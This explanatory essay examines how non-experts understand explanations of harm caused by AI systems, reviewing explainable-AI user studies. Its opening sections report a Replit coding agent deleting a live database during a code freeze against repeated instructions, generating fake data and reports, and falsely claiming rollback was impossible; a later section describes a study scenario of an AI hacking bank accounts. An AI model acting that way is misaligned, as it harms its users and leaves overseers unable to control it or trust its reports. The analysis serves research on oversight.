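# How non-experts understand explanations of harm caused by AI systems

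## What does a lay overseer have to understand when an AI system causes harm?

When an AI system causes harm, someone usually has to explain what the system did, why the harm followed and how things could have gone differently. Engineers write some of these explanations, software computes others from the system's inputs and outputs, and language models now write accounts of their own actions. The people who read them often have no technical training, yet they supervise the systems, hear complaints about them or decide who must pay. How well they understand the explanations is a question for psychology and explainable AI (XAI), the branch of computer science that develops ways to make AI systems intelligible to people.

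In a well-documented case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code by itself. Lemkin directed this one in ordinary English, which programmers call vibe coding. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, serious trouble began on 17 July, the eighth day, when Lemkin complained of fake data and fake reports. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system.

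Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its replies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent generated a confession that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when database queries came back empty, and violated his instructions. It also generated the false claim that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work in this case. Lemkin recovered the data himself. In a statement posted on 20 July and reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. He wrote "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised a refund and a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

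### Four questions about one deletion

Someone in Lemkin's position has to find out what happened, what caused it, what would have prevented it, and what to do now. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless for the others.

Masad's statement establishes the core of what happened, but published accounts differ. NDTV describes the loss of an entire code base, although Masad's post, in the same article, refers to data in a database. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists permanent data loss. This entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents is labelled "AI generated" and does not represent the organisation's official view. A reader who relied on it would believe that the records could not be recovered.

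The cause is harder to understand. The agent's replies gave panic as the cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". SaaStr, Lemkin's own organisation, listed five problems and said the biggest was that the agent had direct access to live data, because the same database was used for testing and for real customers. SaaStr also reported that Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze, and that Replit's platform had no means of enforcing a freeze. Fortune described the freeze as a protective measure, but SaaStr's account implies that it was little more than an instruction in the conversation, which the agent might or might not follow.

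*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) takes from the philosophical literature a definition under which one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. By this definition, the agent's commands and the shared database were both causes of the harm. Miller also describes "opportunity chains", in which an early event makes a later one possible, as when an electrician installs a light switch and somebody later flips it. The shared database likewise made it possible for the agent's commands to cause harm. Why the agent issued those commands remains uncertain. SaaStr repeated the story of the panic, with the word in quotation marks, and the press took it from the replies that Lemkin had posted, but none of these accounts cites a log or other record that would confirm it.

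That gap matters less for prevention than one might expect. A separate development database would have kept the live records safe whatever triggered the agent's actions, and Replit began to introduce one within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, mainly criticises the vagueness of legal duties of human oversight, but also argues that harm arises when people authorise a task in everyday language and the agent carries out many small operations that each look plausible but are harmful in combination. That may well describe other incidents, but it fits this one less well, since a block on destructive commands to live data, which is a control on single operations, would have prevented the harm.

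Lemkin also had to work out what to do next, and he came close to a second, avoidable loss. SaaStr wrote that the false claim about rollback "nearly prevented data recovery". But as The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory documentation already said that rollback covered database changes, and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* still lists connected databases as part of each saved state. Masad's explanation for the false claim was that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". On SaaStr's reading, the missing documentation explains the bad advice after the deletion. Someone who accepted it as a plausible cause of the whole incident would still not know why the data was deleted.

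Miller sorts explanatory questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. People answer what-questions by inferring unobserved events from observed ones. They answer how-questions by working out which causes, if removed, would have prevented the event, and why-questions by mentally undoing events and simulating others in their place. Miller groups what-if questions, such as whether a rollback will restore the data, with how-questions. To answer the rollback question, Lemkin needed to know what the platform could do. Even an accurate account of the agent's supposed state of mind would not have given him that information.

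### Who lay overseers are

Lemkin, an investor building software without a developer, was a *lay overseer*, a person without training in machine learning who must judge, approve, correct or assign responsibility for what an AI system did. Other lay overseers include a caseworker who can accept or override a program's recommendation on a benefit claim, a juror in a lawsuit over a diagnostic system, and a patient or loan applicant who contests a decision. Their needs differ. The juror has to decide what caused the harm and who is to blame, but doesn't have to repair the damage. The loan applicant may care little about causes if she can learn what would get her the loan.

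Experimenters seldom recruit people who are in the middle of a dispute over harm caused by an AI system. They mostly recruit members of the public, often online, and ask them to imagine being an applicant or to judge an invented event. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) is typical. The researchers interviewed nine people and then tested 316 online, all in the role of lay "decision subjects" looking at predictions about individual applicants. The data concerned home-equity credit, which the researchers recast as a request for a higher credit card limit because participants would find that more familiar. They also cut the model's inputs from 23 to six to reduce the load on participants. Results from a set-up like this apply fairly directly to an applicant reading a letter from a bank. They are suggestive at best for a juror, or for a user whose company data has just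 vanished, because the pressure and the amount of material are different.

### Five explanations of one refusal

Loan decisions are nonetheless a convenient way to show how kinds of explanation differ. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account, and learns that an automated system has refused her a loan. Suppose also that the bank's model computes a score between 0 and 100 from her age, income and balance, that the bank lends at 50 or above, and that her score is 42.

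The bank might write that it refused the loan because her balance is too low. This is a *causal explanation*, a statement that an outcome happened because of some factor. It gives one factor and leaves out the rest, which Miller regards as normal because people rarely expect the complete cause of anything. It also answers a question that contains a comparison, usually an unspoken one. "Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?" and "Why did you refuse me when you approved my colleague?" can have different correct answers, so a letter that answers the first may seem evasive to someone who was asking the second.

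A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the outcome to be different. Here, it states that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's balance had been $14,000. Software finds such explanations by searching for an imaginary applicant who is similar to the real one but would have been approved. If *f* is the scoring function and *t* the approval threshold, the real applicant *x* has *f*(*x*) < *t*, and the software looks for an *x′* close to *x* with *f*(*x′*) ≥ *t*. Normally many such *x′* exist. For example, a higher income might also have led to approval, and the bank's letter doesn't have to mention it.

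*Feature importance* shows how much each input raised or lowered one prediction. A common method, SHAP, divides the difference between the individual's score and the model's average score among the inputs. If the average is 55, the applicant might see +3 for income, −2 for age and −14 for balance, for a score of 42. The −14 is the part of that difference attributed to her balance, so she cannot use it to work out how many points another $1,000 would add.

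She would need an *ICE curve* (individual conditional expectation) for that. It shows how the prediction for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. Her curve might rise from 42 at $4,000 to 50 at $14,000 and 56 near $20,000, then fall below 50 again past $30,000. That dip would be odd as banking policy, but a model trained on few young applicants with large balances could easily have one.

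If the bank used a language model to assess applications, there might also be *reasoning text*, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. For example, the model might write that the income is adequate but the balance leaves little reserve for missed payments, so it recommends refusal. These steps may not have produced the recommendation, even though the text reads like a record of how the model reached it. The Replit agent's remarks about panic are first-person causal explanations rather than reasoning text, because the agent generated them after the deletion, in reply to Lemkin's questions.

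### The explanation, the system and the world

An overseer who reads any of these explanations can be right or wrong about three things: what the explanation states and which questions it has enough information to answer; how the AI system would behave in this and other cases; and the world the system describes, in this case who repays loans. Xuan and colleagues insist on separating understanding of the explanation from understanding of the system, because many experiments test whether people have understood a model without checking whether they read the explanation correctly. Günther and colleagues add the step in which people use the explanation to make plans in real life.

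The applicant correctly understands the advice to "increase your balance to $14,000." She decides to earn $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, and expects to qualify at 34. Her plan rests on assumptions that the letter never stated. She assumes that exceeding $14,000 or earning more can't hurt her, and that the advice will still hold when other facts about her, including her age, have changed. She may also suppose that people much like her would get much the same advice. These assumptions could all be true for a model with a simple boundary between yes and no, but for a complicated one they could all be false even though the counterfactual is formally correct. With the curve sketched above, a windfall that took her balance to $35,000 would lead to a second refusal. She would have misunderstood the system despite understanding the explanation, and nothing in the letter could have warned her.

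A person can also reach a correct conclusion by misreading an explanation. Some of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed treated features of an ICE curve as evidence of how important an input was. Suppose the applicant does this, sees a steep line for her balance, and concludes that the balance counted most against her. The −14 shows that she is right about the model, but the curve does not support her inference, and the same habit would lead her to a wrong conclusion with another applicant.

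The applicant can also be mistaken about the world. She may understand the letter and the model perfectly and still wrongly conclude that she is a bad risk. Perhaps her balance is low because she paid off her car last month. She could also raise her score by borrowing $10,000 from her sister for a week, without becoming any more able to repay. The model that Xuan and colleagues trained for their study was 73 percent accurate, so in roughly a quarter of cases even a flawless explanation of its output would explain a wrong prediction. An applicant who knows that she would repay might infer that the explanation is false, but she would do better to accept it as a true account of the model and challenge the prediction.

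### How an explanation can be clear and false

Lemkin easily understood the claim that his database could not be rolled back, though it was false. A text's clarity depends on how well it suits its reader, which is independent of whether the text is true. Suppose the bank's model had marked the applicant down mainly for her age, but the letter still gave her balance as the reason. Most people would find the letter easy to follow and sensible, because lenders do care about savings. Miller would call it a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

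People can find an explanation convincing for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Miller reports psychological research in which people found explanations more believable when they involved fewer causes and when they accounted for several observations. Panic, as an explanation, has both features. It gives one familiar cause for the deletion, the ignored warnings and the broken freeze, whereas SaaStr's explanation listed five items. Lemkin's questioning may also have contributed to the agent's account. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", which already contained most of what the agent then agreed had happened.

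A language model can produce such an account whether or not it has any information about the cause. Torsten Volk, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that the model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". The agent gave its confession and its claim about rollback in the same fluent, contrite style, but the company's chief executive largely confirmed the confession, while the claim about rollback was wrong. Lemkin could not have told which to trust by reading them more closely. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him. He could have checked the rollback claim outside the conversation, by reading Replit's published documentation or trying the rollback function.

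## How do experimenters test whether someone has understood an explanation?

Lemkin could honestly have told a researcher that the false claim about the rollback was clear, but his answer wouldn't have shown whether he understood his situation. More careful experimenters set tasks with known right answers. A person's *measured understanding* is the share of these tasks they get right. Their *self-rated understanding* is how well they say they understand, usually on a numbered scale. People can do well on most of the tasks without understanding much, so a score means little unless the reader knows how the experimenter obtained it.

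### Predicting what the system will do

In *forward simulation*, a person predicts what an AI system will output for a new case. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an unusually careful version with two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year. Participants first studied 16 examples that showed the model's prediction and the true answer, but no explanation. Without looking back at the examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the model's output for the same new cases again.

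Participants can easily score well on such a test without understanding the explanation. If a bank's system approves 70 percent of applicants, a participant who always answers "approve" scores 70 percent. Using equal numbers of approvals and refusals reduces that score to 50 percent. But a participant could also ignore the system and predict who will repay. If 80 percent of the system's approvals and 80 percent of its refusals are correct, someone who predicted repayment perfectly would match the system 80 percent of the time. To prevent both strategies from working, the experimenter needs equal numbers of correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct refusals and wrong refusals.

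| How the participant answers | Ordinary applicants | Half approvals, half refusals | Also half right, half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "approve" | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Predicts perfectly who will repay | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Knows how the system decides | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hase and Bansal balanced their cases so that half of the system's outputs were wrong, and they checked that participants knew this. A bank would not use a system with that error rate, so the scores don't estimate how often an overseer would predict the system correctly at work.

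Another remedy is to add a control group that sees no explanations. Its members can use the same shortcuts, so if they score 70 percent and the people with explanations score 71, the explanations seem to have added about one point. Researchers can also use a control group to measure how much people learn from examples alone. In Hase and Bansal's tests, participants averaged about 63 percent on film reviews and 71 percent on incomes before they saw any explanation. These participants served as their own controls, so some of their later improvement may have come from seeing the examples twice. A separate group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown whether it did.

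A good score on forward simulation shows only that someone can predict what the system will do. An applicant might predict every refusal correctly and still be unable to say which refusals were mistakes.

### Predicting the effect of a changed input

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation as a task in which a person sees the original input, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. For example, the loan applicant might have to predict what the bank would decide if her balance were $14,000. This task is closer to the question of what would have prevented a harm, but it covers only changes to the system's input.

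In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers yes/no questions that the language model GPT-4 had already answered and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. One kind of alteration turns "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" When the volunteers saw GPT-4's own explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700.

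How the researchers altered the question affected the volunteers' accuracy more than the explanations did. Before the volunteers saw any explanation, their accuracy ranged from 36 to 82 percent, depending on the alteration. Explanations then raised accuracy by six points where the alteration supplied extra context, and lowered it by two where another model, GPT-3.5, had written the new question. The experimenter's choice of alterations therefore partly determines the result. If an altered question is nearly the same as the original, people can repeat the original answer, which leaves little for an explanation to improve.

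Sometimes an explanation doesn't contain enough information to settle the altered question, and people fall back on their own knowledge. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tries to limit this guesswork by having human annotators judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each question. Only questions with an implied answer count toward the score. If an explanation implies answers to four of ten altered questions and the model gives the implied answer to three of them, the explanation's precision is 75 percent. This score is useful for judging explanations, but a reader who faced all ten questions still couldn't tell from the explanation how the model would answer the other six.

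### Questions about the explanation itself

Experimenters can ask people questions about an explanation to check whether they read it correctly, since neither kind of simulation tests this. The loan applicant should be able to say from the feature-importance display that her balance lowered her score most. If she is asked how many points another $1,000 would add, she should answer "cannot tell", because the display doesn't include that information.

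Xuan and colleagues measured both abilities in their online study. In an earlier paper, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) had found that people were overconfident when they read information into explanations that wasn't there. A test with only answerable questions would miss that error.

Experimenters have to score answerable and unanswerable questions separately, since a participant who always picks "cannot tell" gets every unanswerable question right. Offering "cannot tell" as an answer also hints that some information may be missing. A letter from a bank doesn't include that hint, so people may be more careful in the test than at home. Full marks show only that a participant understood the explanation, even if the explanation is false.

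### Choosing and rating causes

An experimenter can test whether people can diagnose a failure by describing it and asking them to choose its cause from a list. The experimenter must know the cause, usually from having built it in. The Replit deletion would make a poor test item because it had more than one cause, and marking only one as correct would penalise a sensible answer. A list also makes the task easier than real diagnosis. Someone who would never have thought of the shared database may recognise it as the cause when they see it listed, and with four options a quarter of blind guesses are right.

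Other researchers ask for ratings. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the system each caused the outcome, how much each was to blame, and how foreseeable the outcome was to each. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. That question resembles the legal *but-for test* of whether the harm would have happened without a given act.

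In the first experiment, the average causality rating was 80 for the AI system and 42 for the user. Each party was rated on its own scale, so the two numbers add up to more than 100 and are not shares of responsibility. There is no correct rating, so the ratings measure how people assign causes, not whether they have understood what happened. The researchers deliberately stated each party's contribution explicitly, which left participants little to work out. A juror would first have to establish those facts from contested evidence.

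### Catching wrong outputs

An experimenter can also mix wrong outputs with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones people reject. This is close to what supervisors of AI systems do. Someone who rejects every output will catch every error, so the experimenter must also report the share of correct outputs that people accept. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules may spot a wrong recommendation without looking at the explanation, so the experimenter needs a comparison group that sees the same outputs without explanations to tell whether the explanations helped. An explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing.

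### Why ratings need their own column

Self-ratings are easy to collect, and they measure how an explanation feels to the reader. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that the ratings predicted correct answers. For film reviews, they estimated that moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a weak relationship is still possible.

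In Hong and Roth's study, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by two points. An index that averaged the two would show a substantial improvement, nearly all of it from confidence. This could be worse than no improvement for an overseer, because a person who feels surer without being better informed has less reason to check. Experiments on counterfactual explanations have also shown gaps between satisfaction and accuracy.

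Ratings and performance sometimes go together. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent, and compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. People who rated the agent as more explainable also tended to answer more questions correctly. Answering correctly is not the same as understanding the agent, but the result is a reason to keep collecting ratings. Researchers can tell whether ratings and performance agree only if they report them separately.

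In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín used ratings alone to evaluate an explanation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with probabilities that change as facts become known. They taught 124 people the basics and gave them a five-question quiz. Each participant then saw one of two car-accident scenarios. In one, the facts about the accident raised the probability of severe damage from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. Participants first rated the prediction without an explanation, then saw an explanation that traced how the facts had changed the probabilities, and rated that.

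The researchers concluded that explanations "significantly improved user understanding and trust", but their only evidence for this was participants' ratings. Participants took the quiz, which had right answers, before they saw any explanation, and they did not take another one afterwards. The ratings are also hard to compare because the questions changed. Without the explanation, people rated whether the prediction was clear, whether it was justified and whether they needed an explanation. With it, they rated whether the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Everyone saw the two versions in the same order, and there was no control group. The researchers reported how the ratings were distributed but gave no statistical test of the improvement.

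The written comments are more informative. Some participants noticed that the text described an effect as weak while the diagram showed a large change. The display did not make clear that the text covered one chain of reasoning and the diagram showed the combined effect of all the facts. A question such as "Which fact raised the probability of severe damage most?" would have shown how many people this misled. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that they asked mainly about perceptions, and that people might respond differently if they had to rely on the predictions.

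### How often researchers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a review from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tried to count how many explainable AI papers involved people. The researchers worked with a librarian to search the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic literature. They looked for "XAI", or for words beginning with "explainab", "understandab", "interpretab" or "transparen" next to "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or their abbreviations. They kept English-language work, including preprints, and excluded reviews, which left 18,254 papers.

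They then kept only papers in which a word such as "human", "user" or "end-user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", which left 253. Three people scored each paper, set aside 16 as off topic, and found tests of the paper's method on people in 128 of the remaining 237. The news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives 126 instead of 128. Either number is 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

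The 0.7 percent figure is better read as a minimum, because the team did not open the other 18,001 papers and their search terms did not include "study" or "participants". The Bayesian-network paper has "user study" in its title and abstract but appears to contain none of the required word pairs, so a search like this would count it as untested. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 percent. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five papers included an evaluation with users. The true share may therefore be well above 0.7 percent, though still a minority.

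The hand-scored papers provide firmer evidence. Among those whose abstracts mentioned something like user testing, 46 percent had not tested the method on anyone. Of the 128 that had, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many relied on yes-or-no questions, such as whether participants thought the method was explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse explanation containing grammatical errors.

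### Do simplified tasks predict real decisions?

Even a good test of understanding might not predict the decisions people make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, based on two experiments. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. The system was right 75 percent of the time. It explained its judgments either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

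In the simplified version, which the researchers called a proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the system's decision. They scored 64 percent with either kind of explanation, and most preferred the similar meals. In the realistic version, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Most of the 65 who received both advice and explanations preferred the lists of ingredients. Yet when the system's advice was wrong, they answered correctly more often with similar meals (63 percent) than with lists (48 percent).

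The proxy task did not reveal the difference in accuracy that appeared in the realistic task, and people's preferences reversed between the two. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks require different amounts of effort. People have to think about an explanation to predict a system's decision from it, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the advice. When 11 further participants did the realistic task while thinking aloud, most preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that having to talk made these participants pay more attention.

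The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they compared only two kinds of explanation, on one low-stakes subject. They also concede that realistic experiments take time and money and could slow the field down, and they call for quicker, cheaper tests that do predict how explanations work in real use.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), software agents try out explanations for a stated purpose before any person sees them. The agents did relatively well with explanations that helped people and worse with those that didn't, so this method could save researchers from testing explanations with people when they are unlikely to help. But two of the three purposes were forward simulation and counterfactual reasoning, so much of the evidence shows that software can predict results on the sort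 of task that Buçinca and colleagues distrust.

Another reply is that some overseers do have to study the explanation. A juror or complaints officer is much like a participant in a proxy task, because their job is to examine the account of what went wrong. A caseworker with forty files to approve in a morning is more like the people judging meals. The objection is therefore stronger for routine supervision than for investigations after a harm.

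### Who takes part, and how many

Most of these participants come from online panels such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people complete short tasks for pay. Panels give researchers quick access to people without technical training, which university laboratories often don't. Hase and Bansal used 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved quantities such as conditional probabilities. Their results may therefore overstate how well the explanations would work for lay overseers.

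The drawback of panels is that participants may not pay attention. Buçinca and colleagues asked common-sense questions, including "What color is the sky?", and excluded 28 of 313 people across both experiments based on their answers. Carro and Lagnado admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95 percent on earlier Prolific tasks, and asked them what type of AI system the story had described. Participants can now also have a language model write their answers, and Babakov and colleagues excluded one person for doing this.

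Excluding people who weren't paying attention is different from excluding people who didn't understand. Babakov and colleagues removed three participants by hand, eight for finishing in under 15 minutes, and 25 for scoring below four out of five on the quiz. The remaining 88 had all finished at least a technical or community college and shown that they grasped the basics. We can learn little from their ratings about the people who found the material hardest, who may well include an overseer.

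Researchers can decide how many people they need by running a power analysis, which calculates the sample required to detect an effect of a given size. Carro and Lagnado calculated that 34 people would give their first experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they assumed, and recruited 50. Detecting smaller effects or comparing groups takes more people. Collecting many answers from each person is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses, but from only 32 people spread over ten combinations of explanation and data. Their clearest success was LIME, a feature-importance method, which improved accuracy on the income data by 11 points. The margin of error was about nine points either way, so the real benefit could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points.

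Making ten comparisons also increases the chance of a false positive. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent threshold would still be about 40 percent. Preregistration guards against making too much of such a result. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated plan that states their main comparison, their sample size and their rules for excluding people. Readers can then check, for example, that the researchers chose a 15-minute cut-off before they knew whose answers it would remove.

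## Do people notice what an explanation leaves out?

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. The *scope* of an explanation is the set of questions it contains enough information to answer, and readers usually have to work it out for themselves. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues used interviews and an online experiment to test whether people can identify an explanation's scope, and what helps when they can't.

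### What nine people read into three explanations

None of the nine interviewees had formal training in machine learning, and all had applied for a credit card. The researchers showed them an applicant, Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit scored 31 out of 100, below the 50 needed for approval. The interviewees had two minutes to study each of three explanations of that score: a feature-importance chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves. After each one, they answered four questions using only that explanation and described how they reached their answers.

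No explanation could answer all four questions. The table shows how many of the nine people drew an answer from an explanation that didn't contain it.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score? | answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of this feature raise or lower the score? | answerable | 4 | 6 |
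| If this feature increased, would the score go up or down? | 4 | 1 | answerable |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | answerable | answerable |

People generally found information when the explanation included it, but when it was missing, they often made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that. Xuan and colleagues write that people rarely concluded that the information was unavailable, but the counts are more mixed, adding up to 34 of a possible 63.

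Four people assumed that a feature's contribution in the feature-importance chart showed what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex should increase them. But a feature can also count against an applicant because its value is too high. For example, one input was the percentage of available credit already used, and using more would be unlikely to help an applicant who had used nearly all of it.

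Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most. But the software looks for the smallest change that leads to approval, so it may leave out a feature that greatly lowered the score if undoing that effect would take a larger change. Four people also inferred that a feature must have lowered the score if the counterfactual required it to increase. That doesn't follow, because Alex's record of paying on time might already have raised his score, and improving it further might still be the shortest way to 50.

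All nine used the ICE curves to rank the features. One said that the on-time payment rate had the steepest curve and had therefore affected the result most. But if Alex's rate was about average, it might have contributed almost nothing to the difference between his score and the average score, however steep the curve. All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. They would hold if the model added up points for each feature, but it was a neural network, in which the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

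The same problem affects one answer the researchers counted as supported. To find a way to reach 50, all nine assumed they could add the gains from several ICE curves, which works only if the features don't interact. In the later experiment, the researchers asked about changing a single feature, which avoids the problem.

### Why more explanations did not correct the mistakes

The researchers next put all three explanations on one screen, so that the answer to every question was available. People tended to use the explanation they found most intuitive for every question. One interviewee, who had ranked the features from the ICE curves, thought the feature-importance chart seemed to match and took this as confirmation that the curves could be used for ranking. Another couldn't make sense of the feature-importance chart and ignored it.

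The interviewees then tried a chatbot that used a language model to interpret each question and displayed a suitable explanation from a fixed set. They could get the right explanation by asking, but the chatbot didn't tell them why the first explanation had been the wrong one to use. One person read about feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another wanted to keep using the ICE curves because they showed both Alex's current position and the possible changes.

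By this stage the interviewees had answered the same questions twice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Someone who used the chatbot first might have learned more from it. Still, the interviews show that people can receive the correct information without giving up the inference that misled them.

### What makes an explanation leaky

Xuan and colleagues call these *leaky explanations*, after the programmers' term "leaky abstraction". An abstraction hides complicated machinery behind something simple. For example, a file on a distant server can look like a file on the user's own computer, until the connection fails and the user needs to know where the file is. An explanation is leaky when readers can't judge whether their conclusion follows without knowing something the explanation hides.

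The software produces an ICE curve by varying one feature and holding the rest fixed, but the curve doesn't show this. People don't need to know it to see that Alex's score would rise if he paid on time more often, but they do need to know it to judge whether a steep curve means the feature is important.

This differs from a bias in the reader. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, may explain why the interviewee with the ICE ranking was so easily reassured. Yet even an unbiased reader couldn't tell from the curves alone whether their steepness measured importance. She could still admit that she didn't know, so the explanation isn't the only cause of the mistake. Xuan and colleagues accept this, and attribute the mistake to the combination of what the explanation shows, what the reader wants to know and what she assumes to reach an answer.

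The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Xuan and colleagues propose that when readers ask a question the explanation can't answer, they should be told why it can't and where the answer is, instead of being given a second chart or training. A second chart would solve the problem if readers only lacked information, but the interviews suggest that it often doesn't. Training would be the remedy if bias were the only problem.

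### The experiment with 316 people

The interviews may have encouraged guessing, because people asked "Which three features had the biggest impact?" naturally assume there is an answer. In the online experiment, every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

Each participant saw either feature-importance charts or ICE curves, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions, making six groups of 51 to 54 people. In the first condition, participants received the explanation and a short note on what it showed. In the second, they could also question a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their questions, and why. The third condition, the full Explanation Navigator, added a suitable second explanation.

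The chatbot's language model, GPT-5.1, compared each question with the researchers' prewritten description of the current explanation. The description covered the explanation's purpose, how the software produced it and what it couldn't show. Standard software then computed any new chart, so the language model didn't have to invent numbers. The researchers checked 100 of the 1,251 questions that people asked the full system and found that it had chosen an appropriate tool for 83.

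The design follows research on refutation texts, which are teaching texts that state a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. An earlier paper, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025), proposes that the second explanation should add new information, differ in its level of detail, repeat little and share enough context with the first for people to connect the two. The last requirement can conflict with the others. A second chart that has nothing in common with the first may only confuse people, as the interviewees' trouble with the combined screen suggests.

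Participants practised on two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. The researchers then removed the chatbot and asked participants five questions about each of two new applicants. Four of the five resembled the interview questions, and the fifth asked whether a pattern held for other applicants. For either kind of explanation, six of the ten questions were unanswerable.

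| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated, second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| ICE curves, answerable questions | about 76% | not reported | about 89% |

The two approximate figures for ICE curves are derived from the overall scores in the paper. Without a chatbot, people did very badly on the unanswerable questions. Most of these questions had four options and some had three, so random guessing would have given "cannot tell" on about 28 percent of the feature importance questions. People who had studied the chart did no better than that. With the ICE curves, they did worse than random guessing, presumably because the curves seemed to supply an answer.

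Stating the limits helped, and adding a second explanation helped more. But people who had used the full system gave unsupported answers to more than a third of the unanswerable questions, minutes after it had corrected them or given them a chance to be corrected.

### Did people learn the limits, or learn to answer "cannot tell"?

The chatbot groups do not seem to have simply picked up the habit of choosing "cannot tell", because their score on the answerable questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 percent. Raising their score on the unanswerable feature-importance questions from 28.7 to 65.7 percent by switching answers at random would have meant changing about half of their answers to "cannot tell". Their score on the answerable questions would then have fallen to about 33 percent.

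The check is less conclusive for the people who saw ICE curves and learned only about the limits, because the paper doesn't give their score on answerable questions. Their overall score implies about 72 percent on those questions, roughly four points below the group without a chatbot. This estimate may be unreliable, because it would put them 17 points behind the group with the full system, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two. Two of the paper's overall scores for feature importance also don't match the separate scores they should combine.

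People may also have learned something narrower than the scope of an explanation. The researchers included misreadings from the interviews in the chatbot's descriptions, and the test used much the same kinds of question. A participant could have remembered, without understanding why, that ICE curves can't rank features. That fact would still help a loan applicant, but not with an unfamiliar question or a different kind of chart. Testing people on a new type of question, or a week later, would show how much they had understood.

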